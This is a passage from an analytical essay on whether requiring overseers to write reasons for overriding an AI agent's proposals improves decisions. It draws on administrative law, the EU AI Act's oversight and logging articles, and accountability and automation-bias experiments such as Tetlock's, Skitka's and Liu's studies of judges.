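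These results count against the idea that requiring reasons paralyses government in general. They are weaker evidence about the most contested rules, because much of a department's output is routine and a count of published rules omits those that officials never started. The speed of rulemaking also doesn't show whether officials began to write their records more defensively. The road safety agency may well have retreated while the Interior Department carried on as before.

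The law limits how much explanation officials must give. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about stopping welfare payments, the Supreme Court required officials to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on, but not to write "a full opinion". In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it set out how to decide whether a procedure is worth having. Mashaw explains that courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely an error is, how far the extra procedure would reduce that likelihood, and the cost to the government. The loss formula for overrides uses similar quantities: the harm of a wrong decision, the change in error rates, and the time spent writing.

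An override note takes a minute, whereas the record for a major regulation can take years, so the time spent on each note is hardly a concern. The ossification argument is more relevant to what people do to avoid explaining. An agency that finds explanation too burdensome leaves the existing rule in place, just as an overseer in that position leaves the agent's proposal in place. This inaction is harmful if the agent has proposed closing an innocent customer's account.

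### Where the comparison with override logs breaks down

The requirement to give reasons gets much of its force from courts' power to cancel a decision that is inadequately explained. Deeks distinguishes readers who can reverse a decision, such as higher courts and Congress, from readers who can only criticise it. The power to reverse seems to matter. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott followed up cases that US courts had sent back to agencies and reported in *To the Chevron Station* (1990) that the challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of them. Retailer A's log has no regular reader of either kind. The overseers know that "other" will be accepted as a reason, so they needn't fear that a weak explanation will get their decision reversed.

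Court review also depends on somebody having a reason to complain. The company in *Universal Camera* wanted the Board's order overturned, and the neighbours in *Oakley* opposed a stadium. When an overseer wrongly overrides an agent's decision to close a dishonest customer's account, the customer benefits and the agent doesn't appeal. When the overseer wrongly accepts a closure, an honest customer has good reason to protest. Complaints will therefore reveal bad acceptances much more often than bad overrides, but if the rule requires reasons only for overrides, a reviewer will find none on file for a bad acceptance. An organisation that wants overrides checked has to appoint somebody to read the reasons, since few people will complain about them.

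How much weight advice deserves depends on what advantage the adviser has over the person deciding. The hearing examiner had seen the witnesses. Planning officers had professional training, often knew the site, and could answer councillors' questions at the meeting. The retailer's agent has usually read records that the overseer could also open, so it lacks the examiner's advantage, though it might have a different one. If the agent has gone through two years of orders while the overseer has seen a five-line summary, or if tests show that it is right far more often than the staff, an overseer should need a good reason to disagree. Angelova and colleagues found such a gap in accuracy in bail decisions. But the agent's advantage has to be shown by measurement, and it may hold for missing parcels and not for disputed signatures. A rule that requires reasons for every override assumes that the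 agent deserves deference in every kind of case.

Public law also covers decisions to follow advice, which a rule requiring reasons only for overrides ignores. An English official who holds a discretionary power must actually exercise it. Sales cites a case in which a Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice, and warns that officials could do the same with an algorithm's output. Sales suggests that, to stay within the law, officials should be able to show that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, considered all the relevant data, and exercised more than token oversight. It is hard to see how an official could show this without some record of the cases in which they agreed with the machine. English courts can ask a minister to explain a departure from advice and can also ask whether a minister who followed the advice gave the case any thought,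 and a rule requiring reasons for both overrides and acceptances would draw on both powers.

### What AI law requires now

The EU's AI Act covers logs (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14) and the duties of organisations that use AI systems (Article 26). These articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and as of December 2026 the duties have not yet taken effect. An amending law published in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields where stand-alone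 systems are classed as high-risk. An agent that handles refunds for an online shop probably falls outside these fields.

The EU AI Act's oversight article (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can "disregard, override or reverse" the output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias. The article on users (European Commission, *Article 26*) requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logging article (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires systems to record events automatically. None of the three requires overseers to write down why they did or didn't override the system.

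When software identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, the Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before the organisation acts on it, and the log must identify them. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work. Ignoring a match requires no confirmation. The drafters evidently worried more about people accepting a false match than rejecting a true one. Under Article 86, people significantly harmed by certain high-risk decisions can require the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not its overseer followed the system.

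Some lawyers and researchers want fuller records than the articles specify. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for compliance, because many failures come from how people divide the work and exercise oversight. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, advises companies to document a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A company could decide that override reasons are the best way to prove all this, but that would be its own choice of evidence.

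Some American bail laws require judges to give written reasons for departing from an algorithm's recommendation. Kentucky has such a rule, and so does New Jersey. Under New Jersey's 2014 reform act, a judge who sets release terms contrary to the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the release order. That provision doesn't require an explanation from a judge who follows the recommendation.

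Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that legally required oversight protects people much. Of the 41 policies Green collected from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them rest on the assumption that people can spot an algorithm's errors. Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't do this reliably, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice, and do no better when the advice comes with an explanation. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

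Green also argues that the mandates make flawed systems look safe and shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Written reasons could make such blame easier to assign, because they attach a name and a stated reason to each decision.

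The first charge fits the bail judges and the used-car buyers, whose overrides made things worse on average, but it is less convincing as a claim about overseers in general. Some of those judges did better than the algorithm, and Green acknowledges De-Arteaga and colleagues' evidence that hotline staff overrode many wrong risk scores. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the staff worked, required both a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green lists written justification among the measures that researchers should evaluate.

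Green proposes moving the duty to explain up to the organisation. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a public agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and win approval after public review. If the retailer had to meet that standard, it would need to show, before the agent closed its first account, that its overseers catch the wrong closures they review, and providing an approve button and a text box would not be enough.

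## Does expecting to answer to someone improve judgement?

Courts assume that officials take more care when somebody may check their reasons. Psychologists have tested the same idea since the 1970s, usually by telling some people that they will have to explain a judgement and promising others anonymity. Expecting to explain a judgement often makes people think harder, but it can also make them say what their audience wants to hear. The effect depends largely on who the audience is and when people learn that they will have to explain themselves.

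### Who is asking, and when

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments and set out when accountability produces careful, self-critical thought. People must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, want an accurate answer, care more about how people reach a judgement than about the judgement itself, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People in this position can't prepare an answer they know will please the audience, so they look for weak points in their own view that the audience might notice.

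*Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (Tetlock, 1983) tested whether it matters when people learn that they must justify a judgement. Participants read evidence for and against a murder suspect and judged his guilt. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave more weight to whichever evidence came first, and so did those who learned only after reading that they would have to. The order made no difference to people who knew before they started. This matters for overseers because an agent's conclusion is often the first thing they read, as when the retailer's overseer sees "refund abuse" at the top of the screen. Overseers soon learn that clicking "reject" opens a text box, so they know before reading a case that they will have to justify a rejection, but they also know that they can avoid writing reasons by clicking "approve".

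In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked students for their opinions on political issues. Students who expected to explain themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated opinions towards that person's. Students who didn't know the listener's politics considered more sides of each issue. Those who gave their opinions before learning they would have to explain them mostly defended what they had said.

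Retailer A, which accepts one code from a menu by the end of the shift, meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions.

| Condition | What tends to happen without it | Retailer A's log |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers expect to explain before they form a view | They defend what they have already decided | Fails for acceptances, and is weak for overrides because the code can come hours later |
| They don't know the reader's opinion | They give the answer the reader wants | Fails if managers have said that they want fewer overrides |
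| The reader is well informed and wants accuracy | They settle for something that sounds plausible | Fails, because nobody reads the log unless a customer complains |
| The reader cares how they reached the decision | They worry about the result or about looking consistent | Fails, because a code says almost nothing about what they checked |
| The reader has a legitimate reason to ask | They resent the question and put in less effort | Depends on whether staff think that the log exists to improve decisions or to discipline them |

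Retailer B does better on most of these, since a senior colleague reads the reasons every week and overseers must also explain some acceptances. But after a month or two, the overseers will know what that colleague likes. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that audiences outside the laboratory, such as managers and voters, are seldom unknown. If a company has just spent a lot of money on an agent, its staff can fairly easily guess that managers don't want them to overrule it often.

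Professionals adjust to their audience too. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over information that was more accurate. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise a similar worry about advice from algorithms, warning that people who try to anticipate a third party's preferences may make worse decisions.

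The wording of the request may also matter. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain", and a request to help someone understand a view with a demand to defend it. They think such small changes can affect how people respond, because the first version treats them as colleagues and the second as suspects, though researchers have not fully worked out these effects. "Justify override" is an obvious label for a text box, but it is closer to the second version.

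### Accountability and automation bias

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment much closer to an overseer's job. It used a flight simulation, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, followed their position on a map and watched a set of gauges. A computer aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and recommended which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

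The aid made two kinds of error possible. In an omission error, the aid gives no alert and the person misses the event. In a commission error, the aid recommends the wrong action and the person takes it, even though the gauges contradict the recommendation. A commission error is equivalent to an overseer's missed error, because the person accepts a wrong proposal. An omission error would not appear in an override log, because the aid made no proposal to accept or reject.

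These errors were common when experimenters had not varied accountability. Skitka reports an experiment with 80 students in which an aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without one missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average. They made these errors even though they put the aid's reliability at about 81% on average, below its actual 94%. The aid was still useful, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 events and those without it to 84.

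In the 2000 experiment, the researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and told others that nobody would hold them to account. Some of the accountable students had to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed, or how well they tracked the target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same effect.

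The result is encouraging for override logs that make overseers feel accountable for accuracy. If the retailer makes overseers explain their overrides but ranks them by how many cases they clear in an hour, they will mostly feel accountable for speed, and the simulation gives no reason to expect that to reduce missed errors.

The same group had less success with professionals, in this case airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put them through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. An earlier paper by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also stressed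 how accountable people felt. Evidence about felt accountability is weaker than a difference between randomly assigned groups, because a careful pilot may both feel responsible and check the instruments without one causing the other.

Pilots already answer for the lives of their passengers, so an interview with a researcher may have added little to their sense of responsibility. The same could be true of experienced overseers. A new text box for reasons would then most help people who had not felt that the decision was theirs, such as a temporary worker who approves closures all day to meet targets set by someone else.

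Two smaller experiments found effects of accountability on people working with machines. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which an aid helped them identify targets. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, had 40 people play a game alongside an AI partner. The half who expected an interview afterwards shared more resources with the AI than the others did. No authority figure supervised them during the game, which makes the set-up more like ordinary office work. However, the experiment is weak evidence about overrides, because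 it measured sharing with an AI rather than catching its mistakes.

In all of these tasks, people have something to check the machine against, and in the flight simulation a glance at a gauge is enough. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes "weak" automation bias, in which people follow a system without looking at evidence within easy reach, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. People who expect to be questioned have a reason to look, so accountability could reduce the weak kind. It is less clear that accountability would help people who have looked and still believe the machine is right. The 2000 experiment traced commission errors to both causes.

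AI agents can also be harder to check than a gauge. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct, and that fluent, confident writing makes its errors hard to spot. An overseer may need ten minutes with the courier records to verify "refund abuse". Accountability can motivate the overseer to do that check, but the retailer still has to allow time for it.

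### Judging how people decide or how the decision turns out

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability over outcome accountability, and an early comparison supported this preference. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to estimate how likely others were to hold certain attitudes. Those accountable for their process gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning that the things they called 70% likely turned out true closer to 70% of the time. Accountability for outcomes did not improve calibration. The researchers compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no advice on how to hit.

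Patil and colleagues raise two doubts about such experiments. First, participants under process accountability usually didn't know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they chose methods that almost anyone would accept, which made them thorough. But real organisations tell staff what counts as good procedure, and staff can protect themselves by following it even when it is poor. Second, researchers tended to interview the process groups about their thinking, while some outcome groups only got a bonus for good results, so some of the benefit may have come from being treated as someone worth talking to.

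Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to process, outcome or hybrid accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The tournament had 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters gave probabilities, with written justifications if they wished, and could update both at any time. All three groups had the same training.

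The process group's treatment was close to a strict written-reasons rule. Other trained forecasters rated how useful each person's written justifications were, and these ratings made up half of the person's score. The other half was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The outcome group's scores depended only on accuracy, and the hybrid group's depended equally on accuracy and the process measures.

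The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 |
| Results and process | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Nothing (separate comparison group) | 0.41 |

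The gap between the outcome and process groups grew over time, as the researchers had predicted. They argue that people who answer for results can experiment until they find what works, whereas people who answer for process stay close to the approved method. The last row of the table is less reliable than the others because its forecasters joined by a different route and received no training or feedback. The lack of training doesn't seem to explain their poor score, since outcome-accountable forecasters did equally well with or without it, but the lack of feedback might.

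The one clear advantage of process accountability was that its forecasters passed on knowledge more effectively, so people who read their justifications made better forecasts themselves. It could therefore be worthwhile for the retailer to collect graded reasons to help colleagues and developers, even if they do little for the person who writes them.

Accountability for results alone suits overseers less well than forecasters. Forecasters in this tournament learn the right answer when a question closes, about three times a month, but the retailer may never learn whether a customer whose account it closed was honest. If an agent is right 98% of the time, an overseer who approves everything without reading it is also right 98% of the time. Outcome accountability gives that overseer little reason to start checking unless missed errors count for much more than mistaken overrides, or the retailer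 plants some errors to find.

Pressure for results can also increase mistaken overrides. In *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task* (1986), Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a simple rule for classifying cases that was helpful but sometimes wrong. People who were paid for correct answers relied on the rule less than people who weren't, and got fewer answers right, apparently because they were trying to do better than it. An overseer under pressure to be right may override a good agent for the same reason.

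*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. People performed better under outcome accountability on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and under process accountability on simple ones, by nearly one standard deviation. If that held generally, the retailer might judge process on routine refunds and results on long, changeable tasks.

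The split is too weakly supported to base a policy on. Only three experiments counted as simple, and one of them asked people to invent ideas for new products. Results still varied widely within both groups of tasks. The list of studies also gives one computer simulation the same group sizes as the forecasting tournament, which looks like a copying mistake. The analysis excludes Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because their paper did not report the necessary figures.

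### Giving weight to the wrong evidence

Thinking harder helps only if people think about the right things. Tetlock and Boettger tested this in *Accountability* (1989), an experiment on the "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of useful evidence. Participants predicted a student's grades. Some learned only how many hours a week the student studied, a reasonable clue. Others also received personal details that had little to do with grades. Half of all participants expected to justify their predictions, and the rest expected to stay anonymous.

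The irrelevant details made predictions less extreme. Participants thought it less likely that a student who studied a lot had high grades, or that one who hardly studied had low grades. The effect was stronger among the accountable participants. They tried to use all the information they had, presumably because ignoring a fact is awkward to defend if someone asks about it.

The retailer's overseer could easily make the same mistake. Four of the six lost parcels went through one depot, which is strong evidence in the customer's favour. The agent's summary might add that the customer shops late at night, changed their display name in March and once returned a lamp. An overseer who expects questions may feel obliged to weigh all this and settle on a month's hold, even though the depot evidence was enough to justify leaving the account as it was. More detailed summaries will give overseers more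 irrelevant detail to discard.

Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger found a partial remedy in *The Dilution Effect* (1996). People normally assume that any fact they are told is relevant. When the researchers told participants that this assumption did not hold for the material in front of them, accountable people stopped diluting their predictions, but unaccountable people did not. Accountability seems to help once people know that they may ignore information. Two experiments with professional auditors, by Glover and by Hoffman and Patton (both 1997), also found dilution, but accountability did not make it worse in either, perhaps because auditors have experience in sorting evidence.

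### How far to trust these effects

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska et al., 2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. The reviewers found that accountability had many desirable effects on how people decide and behave, so the idea is unlikely to rest on a few chance results. But 83% of the psychological work took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples, mostly with unrealistic tasks. The reviewers searched published work and conference papers, so experiments that found no effect are probably under-represented. They also caution that findings from behavioural research do not always transfer to public administration.

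Hall and colleagues (2015) list harms that other researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance appraisals. So even if someone could calculate an average effect of accountability, and it was positive, the retailer would learn little from it about its own log.

One experiment came closer to real work. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes a study that gave professional regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can help regulators recall information accurately and avoid giving extra weight to whatever they read last. Unlike the pilots, these professionals seemed to respond to accountability introduced by a researcher.

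Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that vary how accountable people are when they use AI advice are still hard to find. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment were anonymous, so it tested the effect of writing more than the effect of answering to someone. Most of the evidence on accountability when people use machines therefore comes from older aids that announced an event or labelled a target, and hardly any comes from agents that carry out a task over many steps.

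Most of these experiments were also short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. An overseer might see the same text box thousands of times a year. Chang and colleagues' forecasters stayed accountable for ten months, but they received new scores throughout. An overseer at retailer A gets feedback only if a customer complains.

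## Does the act of writing a reason improve the decision?

Most accountability experiments gave people an audience, but few asked them to write. An override log usually involves both, because the overseer writes a reason and knows that somebody may read it. Writing may help people notice a gap in their argument even if nobody reads it, and people who expect questions may take more care without writing anything. Experiments with little or no audience suggest that writing a reason can improve a decision. But the benefit seems to depend on when people write and which side they have to argue, and a short wait may help about as much as writing.

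### Judges who wrote before deciding

Some judges say that a bad result "won't write", meaning that they can't justify it when they try to write the opinion. If so, making judges write their reasons before they decide should change some of their decisions. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested this on working judges in China. The details are in an earlier and longer version of the work, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016).

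The 145 judges, who were attending training courses in Zhejiang province, read about a woman robbed by three men as she drove out of her garage. She chased their motorcycle and hit it with her car, killing one of the men. The judges decided whether this was legitimate self-defence or went too far, which would make it manslaughter, and then chose a sentence. In half the versions, the woman was a government official and the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence, and a separate trial would deal with it, but it gave the judges a reason to dislike her.

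Some judges went straight to the verdict. Others first wrote down the legal and factual reasons for each of the two possible verdicts. A third group had to stay on a page for one minute, with the case still on screen and a suggestion that they reread it.

| | Decided directly | Wrote reasons first | Waited a minute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence, no bribe | 0.74 years | 0.62 years | 0.65 years |
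| Average sentence, bribe | 2.04 years | 0.96 years | 0.98 years |
| Extra sentence for the bribe | 1.30 years | 0.34 years | 0.33 years |
| Time before deciding | 206 seconds | 322 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Confidence in the decision | 72% | 64% | 66% |

Writing reasons first cut the extra sentence from about sixteen months to four, almost entirely because judges became less harsh towards the corrupt official. This estimate is uncertain, since each average sentence comes from only 20 to 27 judges and the reduction was significant only at the 10% level. The bribe had no statistically significant effect on conviction rates in any group.

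Liu also tested whether writing reasons makes judges discount all unfavourable facts about a defendant, including legally relevant ones. The same judges sentenced a waiter who had stolen cash from his co-workers. In half the versions, he had a recent theft conviction, which is a ground for a longer sentence under Chinese law. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether judges decided directly or wrote first, so judges who wrote first still gave it weight.

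Another experiment in the dissertation varied publicity but not when judges wrote. In it, 54 judges decided whether an insurer should pay for the death of a man who drowned while rescuing a boy. Some were told that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions. Of these, 64% awarded full compensation, compared with 62% of the others. This was a weak form of publicity because the students would not see the judges' names, but the result does not suggest that writing needs an audience to have its effect.

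### Writing or waiting?

The judges who waited reduced the extra sentence by as much as those who wrote, though waiting added 78 seconds to the average decision and writing added 116. Writing may therefore help only because it delays the decision. If so, the retailer could lock both the "approve" and "reject" buttons for a minute. Unlike a rule that applies only to overrides, this would make accepting the agent's proposal take as long as overriding it.

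The experiment is too small to show that writing and waiting work equally well. Going by the standard errors in Liu's dissertation, the extra sentence under the two procedures could differ by about a year in either direction. The reduction from waiting also fell just short of significance at the 10% level. Liu's judges waited in a classroom with the case in front of them and an instruction to think, but an overseer with forty closures to review might spend the minute on other work.

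One experiment also suggests that the content of a reason isn't all that matters. Liu asked 77 judges to rule on the will of a man who had left his estate to his mistress instead of the wife who cared for him while he was ill. Before deciding, about half of them had to explain a difficult concept from German property law that had nothing to do with the case. Of these, 68% upheld the will, compared with 46% of the others, a difference of borderline significance. Liu thinks the question put the judges in a legal frame of mind. It also slowed them down, and either effect could explain the difference, even though the judges had written nothing about the will.

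Longer deliberation may help too, though the evidence is mixed. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no sign that sympathy for one side affected the result. But every judge had the same amount of time, so the study can't show that the time prevented such an effect. Liu describes an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, also with realistic case files, in which judges convicted an unsympathetic defendant more often than a sympathetic one.

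In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students accepted fewer flawed AI suggestions when they had to justify each choice. No group had to wait without writing, so this experiment also leaves open whether the writing or the delay helped. An experiment on agent oversight would need at least three groups (no requirement, a timed wait and a written reason). Without the timed-wait group, the retailer could pay for thousands of written reasons when a timer would have worked as well.

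### When explaining a choice makes it worse

Thinking about reasons can also make people's judgements worse. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who just gave their preferences. The same happened when 243 students chose college courses, with expert opinion again as the standard.

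Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to name, even when those features are not the ones that matter, and base their choices on them. Some of the students choosing courses rated every feature of every course instead of looking for reasons, and their choices also moved away from expert opinion. This was probably because considering so many features made the courses look more alike, much as irrelevant details weakened the predictions of Tetlock and Boettger's accountable participants.

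The retailer's overseer could run into this when checking an apology the agent drafted. The email sounds cold, but "cold" feels like a poor reason, so the overseer rejects it for a misplaced comma instead. The agent fixes the comma, and the customer still gets a cold email. Staff reviewing advertising copy or page designs would face this problem more often than staff checking refunds.

Having to write a reason may also lead staff who handle refunds to abandon a correct override. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, expect thinking about reasons to shift attitudes most when people know little about the subject or when a reason against their view is prominent. An agent's summary gives anyone inclined to override it a prominent reason not to. A new member of staff may correctly sense that something is wrong with an account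 closure, start to write, find only "six claims in two months" on the screen, and give up the override.

These are reasons to be careful about asking people to explain hunches, but they don't show that people should stop deliberating. Liu points out that the harmful effects have mostly appeared in matters of taste, while legal judgement is analytical. Most of the retailer's cases depend on facts that somebody can look up. Later tests have given little support to the stronger claim that people choose better after being distracted than after thinking. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* reports a series of experiments in which distraction never led to better decisions.

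### Reasons written after the decision

In another of Liu's experiments, all 81 judges gave written reasons, some before their verdict and others after it, on the next page. In the case, a poor man rushing his wife to hospital in labour hit somebody with his motorcycle, and the victim spent 56 days in hospital. The law required the man to pay in full, which he could not easily afford. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 65% ordered full payment, compared with 32% of those who decided first. The judges who wrote first also awarded a third more on average, about 183,000 yuan compared with 138,000.

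Judges who decided before writing their reasons were more confident in their decisions than judges who wrote first (69% against 56%), even though both groups had written reasons by the time Liu asked. Liu takes this as a sign that the judges who decided first used the writing to convince themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so the gap could equally have arisen because writing first made the other judges doubtful. In the robbery case, judges who wrote first were less confident than those who never wrote, which suggests that doubt explains at least part of the gap.

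Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, show how easily a trained person can defend a decision that began with a bias. They confirmed that legally irrelevant facts swayed Chinese judges, then examined how the judges justified the results. Judges stretched or narrowed legal concepts, argued that a law did or didn't apply, found or denied that one event had caused another, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. The "won't write" effect can stop a bad decision only if there is no respectable argument for it. The retailer's refund policy probably contains enough words like "excessive" and "reasonable" to support either closing an account or leaving it open, so an overseer who dislikes a rude customer will easily find a reason to write down.

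People can also give sincere reasons without becoming less biased. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) reports an experiment in which a nationally representative sample judged policies, with some people giving reasons and others estimating costs and benefits. Giving reasons made people respond more to the size of a policy's effects but barely reduced their preference for their own party's policies. Estimating costs and benefits did reduce that preference. Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure helps only if it disrupts the thinking that produces the bias. An overseer who trusts the agent has a similar loyalty and could honestly write "the order history supports closure" after reading only the summary. A form that asked how many of the missing parcels went through each depot would be harder to complete without checking.

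Leaving the writing to someone else seems to be worse than writing late. Liu tested this in the published article because many judges decide a case and have a clerk draft the opinion, and found that delegation reinforced the bias. A likely explanation is that the judge gets back a set of arguments for the conclusion already reached, without having to search for them and perhaps fail. The retailer would create the same arrangement if its agent offered to fill in the reason box after the overseer clicked, which is close to how judges in Shenzhen have used a language model, according to Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*

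People could disagree about which decision was better in the motorcycle case. Liu treats full payment as the more careful answer because the law required it, but others might think that reducing the award was fairer. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, call cases hard when the formal rule conflicts with fairness. They argue that earlier research on reasons and bias had not examined whether giving reasons makes judges less willing to depart from the rule in such cases, though Liu's experiment comes close. Their four preregistered experiments test this, and also whether an exception made in one hard case affects the ruling in a later easy one.

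Whether writing reduces bias or enforces rules matters for overseers because many useful overrides are exceptions, made when a policy that works for most customers would treat one badly. Arguing for mercy takes more effort than citing the three-claim rule, and the argument sounds weaker. If writing mainly pushes people towards the rule, the retailer will get more consistent decisions but fewer deserved exceptions. That might be acceptable for refunds under $20 but not for closing an account that someone uses to run a small business.

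### Making people argue against themselves

What people have to write may matter as much as when they write it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked volunteers to answer two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and to give the probability that each answer was right. They were usually overconfident. For example, answers they called 72% likely on average might be right only 63% of the time.

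In one experiment, volunteers wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both answers before choosing. In another, volunteers chose first and then wrote one or two reasons. For comparison, each person also answered questions without writing anything.

| What people wrote | People analysed | Overconfidence without writing | Overconfidence with writing | Did calibration improve significantly? |
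|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | Yes |
| One reason for their own answer | 66 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | No |
| One reason against their own answer | 55 | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | Yes |
| One reason for and one against | 68 | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | No |

Writing a reason in favour of the chosen answer made almost no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. This result also counts against the idea that any extra effort helps, since these people had to stop and write too. Interruption alone did little in this task, unlike in Liu's robbery case. One possible explanation is that people can find something new by rereading a case file, but not by looking longer at a question about the Sabines.

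Writing a reason against their chosen answer improved people's calibration but barely changed their accuracy (from 64% to 65%). Writing the full list of reasons raised accuracy by only four percentage points, which could be chance. For the retailer, better calibration would help mainly if overseers could act on their doubts, for example by passing a closure to a colleague or opening the courier records. An overseer who can only approve or reject will often click the same button as before, even when less sure.

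Asking for one reason on each side was not enough. People often wrote a strong reason for their answer and then a token objection that only qualified it. Koriat and colleagues also had another 44 people write one reason for each answer before choosing, and that didn't help either. This result counts against the view that reasons should come first, though the researchers note that they couldn't stop people from silently picking an answer before they wrote. Nobody can stop an overseer from doing that either. The best evidence for writing first therefore comes from Liu's study, which gave judges cases designed to provoke a strong feeling that a second look might correct.

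Liu's two prompts fit the pattern that Koriat and colleagues found. In the robbery case, judges wrote reasons for both verdicts and were 7 points less confident than judges who decided directly. In the theft case, they wrote only why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate and were 6 points more confident, a difference of borderline significance. Liu attributes these opposite results to the cases themselves, because feeling and law conflicted only in the robbery case. Judges who merely waited also lost confidence in the robbery case but not in the theft case, which supports that explanation. But waiting didn't make them more confident in the theft case, so arguing for a single conclusion may have added some confidence.

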